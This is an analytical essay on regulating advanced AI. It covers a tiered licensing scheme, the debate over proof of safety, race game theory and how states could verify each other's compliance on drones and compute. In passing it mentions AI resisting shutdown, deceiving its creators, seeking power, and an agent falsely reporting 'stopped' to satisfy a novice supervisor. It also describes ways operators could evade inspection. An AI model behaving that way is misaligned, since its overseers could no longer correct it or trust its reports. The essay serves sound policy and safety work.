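The scheme counts how many of three traits a system has to a high degree. Autonomy is strong if the system can carry out long tasks or complex actions in the real world without much human oversight. Robots and financial trading bots qualify, but OpenAI's GPT-4 doesn't. Generality is strong if the system has a wide range of uses, does tasks nobody trained it for and can learn new ones. GPT-4 qualifies. Intelligence is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best, and a general model must do so across many tasks. GPT-4 doesn't meet this standard, but OpenAI's later model o3 does. The institute defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that is strong in all three traits.

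| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No strong trait | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | One strong trait | Nothing | National authorities audit the system, and testers attack it with and without access to its internals |
| 2 | Two strong traits | The developer registers with its national authority | Authorities approve the company's assessment that the risk of major harm is below a permitted level |
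| 3 | Three strong traits | The authority approves a safety and security plan | Authorities certify a formal proof that the system meets its specifications, including controllability, cybersecurity, resistance to misuse and a kill switch nobody can remove |
| 4 | More than 10²⁷ computing operations in training, or 10²⁰ per second in use | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the limit | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the limit |

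In tier 3, the proof must show that the system will never resist being turned off. The proposal doesn't specify how much risk is permitted in tier 2. The institute cites nuclear regulation as a precedent, claiming that US regulators approve a nuclear plant only if its yearly risk of a meltdown is below one in a million. That is 100 times stricter than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's usual benchmark of one in 10,000.

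Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, explains the limits on computing in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* (2025). He treats computing as a rough proxy for ability that regulators can measure. By his estimate, about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips perform 10¹⁸ operations per second, so the limit for use, 10²⁰ operations per second, corresponds to about 100,000 chips. At full speed, those chips would reach the training limit of 10²⁷ operations in 10⁷ seconds, or just under four months. Elon Musk's company xAI already had a cluster of that size in 2024.

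Aguirre concedes that better algorithms could make the limit obsolete. He cites a finding that the computing needed for the same image recognition performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If leading models improved as quickly, a developer could match a system at the limit five years later with about a hundredth of the computing.

### Four systems in the tiers

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Tier |
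|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Weak | Weak | Strong | 1 |
| Self-driving car | Strong | Weak | Strong if it drives as well as an expert | 1 or 2 |
| Armed drone that finds and attacks tanks | Strong | Weak | Strong if it recognises tanks as well as an expert | 1 or 2 |
| Leading AI agent of late 2026 | Strong | Strong | Strong | 3, or 4 if it exceeds a computing limit |

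AlphaFold fits the scheme well. It is better than any human at its one task but can't act by itself, so an audit seems enough.

The scheme sets stricter requirements for a self-driving car when it drives better. A car that drives worse than an expert has only one strong trait and needs only an audit. Once its makers improve it to expert level, they must also show that the risk of major harm is below a set limit. Treating ability as a source of danger makes sense for a system that might outwit its operators, but a car is more likely to kill somebody because it drives badly.

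The drone has the same problem, and the tiers also ignore how much harm a system can do in its intended use. An unarmed drone that photographs tanks would be in the same tier as an armed drone that destroys them. Only tier 3 explicitly requires a kill switch, so an army could field the armed drone without any stop command unless an auditor objected. The rule that national authorities must approve a system wherever it can be used is also hard to apply to weapons. Taken literally, it would require an army to get its enemy's approval for any weapon that could be used in the enemy's territory.

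Aguirre accepts in a footnote that especially risky uses should get more scrutiny, and suggests a higher tier for an AI system with expert knowledge of viruses, even if it is narrow and passive. Moving the drone up to tier 3 would require a kill switch, but it would also require a proof of everything in the specification. If the specification included telling a tank from a bus on camera, nobody could supply that proof. It would be more practical to require a stop command for any machine that can kill, whatever its tier, and to base the permitted failure rate on the severity of the harm, as engineers already do.

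The agent is general, intelligent and autonomous. The Future of Life Institute put o3 in tier 2 in early 2025 because it counted o3 as general and intelligent but not autonomous. By late 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra could spend most of a day breaking into AISI's simulated network without human help. No deployed agent of this kind has the proof that tier 3 requires. AISI's leaders told the British prime minister in November 2026 that there were "no known methods" to ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*).

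A developer could move its agent down to tier 2 by removing one of the traits, for instance by requiring human approval for every action. The scheme's supporters would welcome this, but the change may not last, because a customer can connect a passive model to tools and let it run by itself. A regulator would therefore also have to decide who must provide the proof when a customer makes a system autonomous.

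### A standard or a ban

The institute defends its proposal by arguing that AI companies should face the same burden as other sellers of dangerous products. A carmaker can't sell a car that nobody can steer, and the institute thinks AI companies shouldn't sell systems they can't show they control. It expects the first company to meet the standard to make a great deal of money, which would draw investment into research on control. It also expects proof-carrying code written by AI to make it possible to prove that a system is under control. It doesn't trust voluntary commitments because a company that keeps them may lose to one that doesn't.

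Max Tegmark, the institute's co-founder, defended this approach in a debate with Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan (Shapira, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*). Tegmark's main example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He said it had harmed more than 100,000 American babies. The usual estimate is about 10,000 babies worldwide, very few of them American, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had refused to approve the drug. The true history supports his argument better, because the manufacturer was required to show that the drug was safe and failed to do so.

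Ball objected that regulators don't ask companies to prove a negative. Aviation authorities certify an aircraft's parts and the way its makers manage risk, but nobody has to prove that the aircraft will never crash. He also argued that researchers must build much of a system before they can find out whether it is safe. If only approved groups were allowed to do that work, they would have a monopoly, which he considered dangerous in itself. And an agency with power over such a general technology would attract people who wanted to block the technology for reasons other than safety, such as protecting their jobs.

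He preferred to let courts deal with harm as it occurs and to write standards gradually from experience. He also favoured controls at physical bottlenecks, such as companies that make DNA to order. But he conceded that lawsuits work badly for disasters so large that they would bankrupt any company. Tegmark replied that people could learn from car crashes because each one was small, but that even one mistake with a hydrogen bomb would be too many.

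Much of the disagreement between Ball and Tegmark comes from their estimates of the danger. Ball put the probability of a catastrophic AI takeover at around 0.01%. Tegmark kept to his estimate of over 90% for losing control if governments do nothing. Somebody who agreed with Tegmark would accept almost any burden to prevent that, including those of tier 3, which somebody who agreed with Ball would see little reason to accept.

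Tier 3 would be a ban for now, as the critics say. In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark (2024) comes close to accepting this when he compares AGI to a drug awaiting FDA approval. But unlike a drug company, the developer of a leading agent doesn't know what a successful application looks like.

The comparison with other industries supports tier 2 much better than tier 3. Nuclear and aviation regulators accept estimates of risk backed by evidence, and a reader of Tegmark's essay pointed out that no industry seems to have claimed a proof of safety. Tegmark asked only for quantitative guarantees in the essay, as does Aguirre in his outline of a licensing system. In the debate, Tegmark said he would be happy to start with a single requirement, a good quantitative case that a system won't overthrow the US government.

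A more workable tier 3 would require proof for the parts engineers can describe exactly, such as the stop circuit and its isolation from the model, and a numerical limit for everything else. Today's agents might still fail to meet it, but their developers would know what to measure.

Aguirre wants stricter liability in the meantime, since the EU AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force. Companies would have to pay for harm from systems with all three traits even without proof of carelessness, and executives could face criminal charges in some cases. A developer could avoid the strict rules by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Stricter liability would do little about the drone, because US law bars most lawsuits against the government over combat.

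### Why rivals might each adopt the standard

A company facing such rules will warn that China won't follow them. Tegmark's October 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars* addressed this objection and argued against a strategy that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called an "entente". Under that strategy, democracies would build powerful AI quickly, keep advanced chips from their adversaries, use their lead to gain military superiority, and then share the benefits with countries that support them.

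Tegmark argued that nobody can win the race to AGI, because researchers are closer to building it than to controlling it. An uncontrollable system built by a US company would threaten the US government, and one built by a Chinese company would threaten the Communist Party. He concluded that each government has a selfish reason to stop its own companies, whatever the other does. They would begin with national standards, as they did for drugs and aircraft. Regulators would later align the rules to make exports easier, and the two governments would press other countries to adopt them so that developers couldn't move to places with laxer rules.

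One reader replied that some leaders would risk losing control rather than let a rival win. Either government could also impose strict standards on consumer products while its military secretly built AGI.

An example with invented numbers shows when this objection succeeds. Suppose today's situation is worth 0 to a country, being the only one with controllable AGI is worth 1, and a rival having it is worth −1. Losing control is worth −10 to both countries, whoever causes it. If one country builds AGI alone, the chance of losing control is 20%. If both race, they take less care over safety and the chance rises to 25%, with each equally likely to win.

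If the rival abstains, racing is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so the country should abstain too. If the rival races, abstaining is worth −0.8 − 2 = −2.8, but joining the race is worth −2.5. Each country would then abstain only if it trusted the other to do so. If the chance of losing control is 90%, rising to 95% if both race, abstaining is better whatever the rival does (−9.1 against −9.5 if the rival races). Tegmark's argument therefore holds if the danger is about as high as he estimates. In the debate he said Amodei's estimate was 15% to 25%, and in that range the two countries would probably need a way to check on each other.

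Other readers questioned whether governments could enforce the standards for long. One expected dangerous systems to need less and less computing power and to run on home computers within about ten years, so that governments would have to inspect or confiscate people's computers. Another pointed out that Tegmark recommends "tool AI" but defines it as AI that people can control, which leaves open whether a general assistant qualifies. Tegmark answered that companies would have to supply a quantitative guarantee before putting a system on the market.

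He also wrote that today's military AI is tool AI "because military leadership does not want to lose control of its technology". Self-interest gives an army a reason to want a working stop command, but doesn't ensure that it has one. The US Army wanted to keep control of its Patriot batteries, for example, but they shot down two friendly planes.

Events since 2024 have given the prediction little support. Neither country has adopted anything like the tiers, and NSPM-11 pushes US agencies towards faster deployment. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes an international dialogue in 2026 at which the US official emphasised adoption and economic growth. In written submissions before the dialogue, governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Pekingnology's report on a panel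 in the US Capitol with Tegmark and two Chinese scholars said that in spring 2026 Washington was still debating whether it could discuss AI safety with China separately from technological rivalry.

Aguirre relies less on self-interest alone. He agrees that the United States and China must each decide independently not to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. But he then wants an international agreement with strong verification, so that each country knows the other isn't cheating.

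### Other proposals for common standards

*Affirmative safety*, the 2024 proposal with illustrative limits on risk, also puts the burden of proof on developers but doesn't sort systems by traits. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is a one-sentence call for a prohibition. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are meetings of senior scientists from China and Western countries. The Manchester Compact is an agreement that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to reach when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

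| Proposal | Property | Level | Evidence | Authority | Military systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's tiers | Safety and controllability | Open in tier 2, proof in tier 3 | Audit, risk assessment or formal proof | National authorities | No exception, but no mention |
| *Affirmative safety* | Low risk to society, including from loss of control | Regulators set it, for example 1 in 100,000 | Behaviour, internals, training and company practices | Regulators | No rules for weapons |
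| Statement on Superintelligence | Safe and controllable development | None | Scientific consensus and public support | None named | No exception, but covers only superintelligence |
| International Dialogues | No crossing of red lines | Zero crossings | Developers' demonstrations and independent audits | Domestic authorities, with international coordination | No rules for ordinary weapons |
| Manchester Compact | People can notice failures and step in | None yet | Checks by independent experts | Governments, through the G20 | No mention |

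*Affirmative safety* describes evidence in the most detail. In one suggested test, called sandwiching, a novice gives an AI system feedback during training, and an expert then checks whether the system has learned the task or only how to satisfy the novice. For example, a trainee supervisor might approve any agent that replied "stopped", while an expert would check whether the programs it had started were still running. Developers would also have to show that they could protect the system from theft and respond to an emergency. A defence ministry could supply all of this evidence, but the proposal covers highly capable AI that could harm society as a whole, so it would not apply to a drone with narrow skills.

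The Statement would allow the development of superintelligence only after "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support (Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). It doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus or who decides when there is one. Tegmark said the vagueness was deliberate, because broad agreement on the aim would create the political will for experts to draft a law. The institute's website lists 134,015 signatures.

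According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the institute's polling found 64% agreement with the Statement and 5% support for the status quo. Tegmark told Ball that 95% of Americans didn't want a race to superintelligence. If he meant the same poll, he was counting everyone who didn't support the status quo, including people with no firm opinion.

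The red lines proposed at the International Dialogues come closest to a test that an agent can fail today. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes the 2024 meeting in Beijing, where scientists called for red lines against AI systems that can replicate or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. The red lines also cover autonomous cyberattacks that cause serious losses, which the agents in AISI's network test could probably carry out.

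In Venice later that year, the scientists proposed that developers show their own governments that their systems won't cross these lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) also asks states to prepare for emergencies and fund independent research on verification. Countries could enforce the standards by shutting non-compliant developers out of their markets, but this would pressure only companies, not military laboratories that sell nothing abroad. Chinese and Western scientists continued the dialogues in Shanghai in July 2025, even as relations between their governments worsened.

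Burnham announced his plan on 30 November 2026. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails". One is that AI must do what people want and that "we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". This resembles the two conditions for controllability in TS 8200, but doesn't specify how quickly people must be able to step in. The others require developers to disclose risks and report incidents quickly, let independent experts check their work, and keep AI out of the hands of bad actors. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, though it has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

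The announcement doesn't mention armed forces. Including them would make agreement harder, because the G20 includes the United States and Russia, which had resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons in Geneva days earlier. If the Compact leaves armed forces out, Britain could still apply the same standard to its own drones through JSP 936.

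## How states could check each other's compliance

If Britain required its drones to lock their weapons within two seconds of a stop command, other governments would have to take its word that the drones did so. In arms control, "verification" means checking whether another state is keeping its promises. Inspectors have done this for missiles and chemical weapons, but controllability depends largely on software, which is much harder to inspect.

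### What an inspector can't see

The physicist Altmann (2024) explains in *Verification Is Possible* that an armed drone flown by remote control and one that chooses its own targets may differ only in their software. A ban on all armed drones would be fairly easy to check, because inspectors could look for bomb bays and mounting points under the wings. But about 40 countries own armed drones and are unlikely to give them up.

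Inspectors could ask to read a military drone's software, but an army would refuse because the code would show an enemy how to fool the drone. Even if the army agreed, it could install a different version the next day. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warned in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that making a drone fully autonomous might take only a software switch.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) rates the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. It predicts much faster progress for rules on data centres, which states can't verify today but probably could after the same effort.

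| Mechanism | What the inspector gets | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed command records | A code that can later show whether anyone altered a recording | Proposed, though the components exist |
| Witnessed stop tests | The measured time of a stop | Proposed, though some states observe each other's exercises |
| Monitoring of computing sites | Chip counts, power readings and sealed records of data traffic | Inspections and power meters are available, but the traffic recorder is only a design |
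| Hardware attestation | A signed statement of which software is running | Available on commercial chips, but not secure enough against a state |
| Cryptographic proofs | Evidence for one claim and little else | Demonstrated in research on AI models, but not on weapons |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Testimony and secretly collected information | In use |

### Sealed records of human commands

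Inspectors can't establish in advance that a drone will wait for a human's order before attacking, so Gubrud and Altmann propose checking afterwards whether a human ordered each attack. Their scheme uses a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing even one bit of the file produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash.

Suppose the patrol drone destroys a truck near a border, and the neighbouring state claims that no human authorised the attack. Under the scheme, the army could answer as follows:

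1. The control station records the operator's screen, the operator's hands, the commands, and identity codes for the operator and commander. The army keeps this recording.
2. The operator orders the attack at 10:42:15. A "glass box", a device whose design is public, stores the time and a hash of the recording.
3. The drone fires at 10:42:17. A second glass box on board stores that time and a hash of the drone's own data. It then receives and stores the code from the control station.
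4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the codes on their next visit. The codes tell them nothing about the attack.
5. Months later, when the recording has lost its military value, the organisation asks for it and calculates the hash again.

If the hashes match, nobody has altered the recording since the glass box sealed it. The times show that the command came before the shot, and the station's code on the drone shows that the two were in contact. The army does not have to reveal the targeting software, because the recording contains only what the operator saw and did.

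The screen could still reveal details of the software, such as which objects it marks as possible targets. To avoid this, the army could hash each part of the recording with its own secret random number and have the glass box store a hash of the results. The army could then release the commands and the video of the operator's hands, but only the hash of the screen video. The random numbers prevent inspectors from identifying a short command by hashing every likely one. However, without the screen video, inspectors can't judge whether the operator had enough information to decide.

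A complete recording can't show that the operator thought about the decision, because someone who approves every target the software suggests will also leave a complete recording. Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. An army could also stage the recording or use drones it never registered. Altmann suggests looking for reactions too fast for a human, or for a swarm that splits into more groups than the available operators could control.

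The treaty organisation could also select attacks at random to check. If an army had falsified 5% of its records, and every check of a false record exposed it, 59 checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. But nobody knows how often a check would expose a false record. Altmann says the scheme still needs development and testing, including a systematic study of how states might cheat.

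The glass boxes could also record when each stop command was given and when the weapon locked. Inspectors would then have evidence from real operations of whether weapons met the two-second rule, including failures under jamming that a staged test might miss.

### Witnessed tests of stopping and recall

Some European security agreements let states observe each other's military exercises and inspect bases, and Altmann wants a treaty on autonomous weapons to include similar obligations. During these visits, inspectors could choose drones at random, ask operators to stop or recall them, and time how long the drones take to respond, all without seeing any code. By the rule of three, 300 stops without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 1%.

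The test result would apply only to the software installed that day, which might include a special mode for inspections. The army would also worry about inspectors recording the radio signals that carry its commands. It could send the commands by cable instead, but the test would then not show whether jamming could block them. Rival states do not appear to have tried such tests on autonomous weapons.

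A physical lock on the weapon would make cheating harder. Gubrud and Altmann suggest that operators and commanders carry physical keys containing codes that the weapon needs to operate. If the firing circuit stayed open until it received a fresh code from the control station, inspectors could examine and seal that circuit without seeing the targeting software. The army would have to open each drone and break the seal to get around the lock, which is slower and easier to detect than a software update. The military drawback is that the drone could not fire while an enemy was jamming its radio.

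### Large computing sites

States would need different methods to check compliance with an agreement on training AI models, such as a limit on computing power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into checking that declared computing is what the operator claims and checking for undeclared computing.

Inspectors could begin by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that such access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Power meters can show that a site is doing a lot of computing, but not whether it is training an AI model or simulating the climate.

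*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperates. But nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. A developer could also hide the size of a training run by splitting it between sites. The training run for the language model BLOOM, which took 5.8 × 10²³ operations, could in theory have looked like 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each.

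*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of sealed records to a whole data centre. The proposed device would hash all data entering or leaving the centre. The inspector would receive only the hashes and could later challenge the operator to submit the original data to a secure facility, which would rerun the computation. With 3,200 random challenges, the inspector would have a 96% chance of catching an operator who misreported one record in 1,000.

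Passive optical splitters would let each side observe the connections it cares about, so neither would have to trust a processor made by the other. Nobody has built a device that does this yet, but Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. The device couldn't detect a secret data centre, or someone carrying results out of a known one on a disk.

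States could track AI chips to find secret sites. A server at a known location can send a chip a coded message and time the response. Because no signal travels faster than light, a response within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* assesses this kind of method as a way to enforce US export controls. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it in a device elsewhere.

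A state could monitor a rival's data centres to learn how much computing went into a drone's AI model, but this would not show whether the drone obeys a stop command, because the finished model may run on a few chips inside the aircraft.

### Hardware that attests its software

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that can sign a statement about the software running in it. Nvidia's H100 AI chip has one, with a secret key that the manufacturer builds in. A similar chip in the patrol drone could sign a hash of the flight software. Inspectors who had witnessed a stop test could later check that the drone was still running the same version, without reading the code.

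The army would own the chip and could spend years trying to extract the key. It could also connect the weapon to a second computer that the inspectors didn't know about. Ansari thinks that states could attack individual chips but would find it impractical to attack thousands. The more serious danger is a hidden flaw added during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip. Ansari therefore recommends hardware that leaves evidence of tampering rather than tamper-proof hardware, and concludes that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature.

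Even civilian customers can't yet rely on attestation from the main AI services. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that Google and Amazon offer protected computing but don't extend it to their services for running AI models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI don't document any such feature. It estimates that providers could adapt existing technology within two or three years.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers extending secure hardware to drones, but warns that a state could stop the verification and break its commitments at any moment. A state might do so at the start of a war, when those commitments would matter most.

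### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In principle, a ministry could prove that the software with a particular hash always locks a drone's weapon in time, while keeping the software secret. Inspectors would still need attestation to know that the drone was running that software.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that a full cryptographic proof can take hundreds of seconds for each query to a model with billions of parameters. The paper proposes sealing a record of the computation and opening only a few randomly chosen entries, which reduces the time to milliseconds. But this proof is weaker because it depends on statistical differences between models.

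*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that stores hashes at intervals through a model's layers. A customer can then choose part of the computation and have secure hardware repeat it. This check can show that the provider ran the promised computation, but a drone could run the promised model and still ignore a stop command.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence

Whistleblowers need no new technology, and they can reveal secrets that inspectors didn't know to look for. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its scientists, defected in 1989. The treaty banning such weapons had opened for signature 17 years earlier.

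Baker and colleagues say that how well whistleblowing works depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. If 200 people know about a violation and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, there is an 87% chance that at least one does. With ten people, the chance is about 10%. A few programmers could add a hidden autonomous mode, but an army would need large tests and many more people to rely on it in battle. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann expect national intelligence to reveal any prohibited activity large enough to pose a strategic threat.

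### The comparison with nuclear arms control

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, use nuclear agreements as their main model. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz argue that no comparable measurement exists for harmful behaviour in an AI system, and that interpretability isn't mature enough to provide one.

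This is true of an AI system's future decisions, but inspectors can time how long a system takes to stop. The comparison with missiles fails mainly because the test result may not last. Someone has to work on a missile's warheads to change its neutron reading, whereas an army can change a drone's behaviour with a software update. A sealed firing circuit is closer to the missile case because the army would have to physically alter each drone to change it.

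Sealed information can also be used to check compliance with AI standards. In 1990, the physicist Richard Garwin proposed cryptographic commitments for declaring NATO and Soviet forces in Europe, according to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025). A state could declare the location of every unit in sealed form and open only the entries that inspectors chose to check.

Fujimoto and Benz also discuss the Biological Weapons Convention, which is probably a closer comparison. It still has no formal verification system, partly because private companies do much of the research and the same work can have peaceful or military uses. Nuclear arms control has problems too. New START, which limited US and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

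Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into an arms control "dead zone" in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Civilian and military AI are so similar and intertwined that inspectors would have to examine a country's economic and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies make military AI recognisable, for example by giving it distinct hardware. This would help inspectors find military systems, but they would still have to determine whether a human controlled them.

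### Rules that nobody can fully check

A state that obeys an unverifiable rule may lose to one that secretly breaks it. Altmann warns that fear of this can lead even honest governments to cheat. Cankaya and colleagues quote a 2025 interview in which US Vice President JD Vance, asked about pausing dangerous AI development, said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too.

States regularly respect some rules that have no compliance measures. Gubrud and Altmann cite the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets and blinding lasers as examples. Those weapons offer little military advantage, whereas an autonomous drone can react in a fraction of a second and keep fighting when its radio link fails.

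The amount of verification a rule needs depends on what a state gains by breaking it. Suppose a state gains 10 units if it cheats undetected and loses 50 if it is caught. It can expect to lose by cheating if the chance of detection exceeds one in six. If undetected cheating could win a war and was worth 200, the chance of detection would have to exceed 80%, which no current mechanism for verifying weapons rules can guarantee.

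A rule that a human must order every attack could be in this more difficult group. A stop requirement is different, because an army usually wants its own drones to stop when told to. Fujimoto and Benz add that each country may also want its rivals to keep humans in control, since it has more to fear from a machine that nobody commands. If only one state adopts a stop requirement, its weapons will cost and weigh somewhat more and perhaps be somewhat easier to jam, but they will also be more reliable.

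Armies could also benefit from sharing test methods, even if they kept the results secret. For example, a published procedure for testing whether a drone can be stopped under jamming would help any army that used it and would reveal little about any particular drone. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) calls for "AI safety in parallel", which it describes as modest and pragmatic. Researchers from both countries are studying more ambitious options. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines oversight, proofs and technical infrastructure as ways to check safety commitments, and says that these mechanisms vary in maturity.

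Incident reports could help prevent an accident from starting a war. If a faulty drone crossed a border and fired, the government responsible might be unable to explain why or convince its neighbour that the attack was unintended. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

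Sealed records would make such reports more credible even without a treaty. Altmann suggests that a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes and confirm that a recording is authentic. A government could still refuse to release an embarrassing recording, but one fabricated after the accident would not match the hashes.
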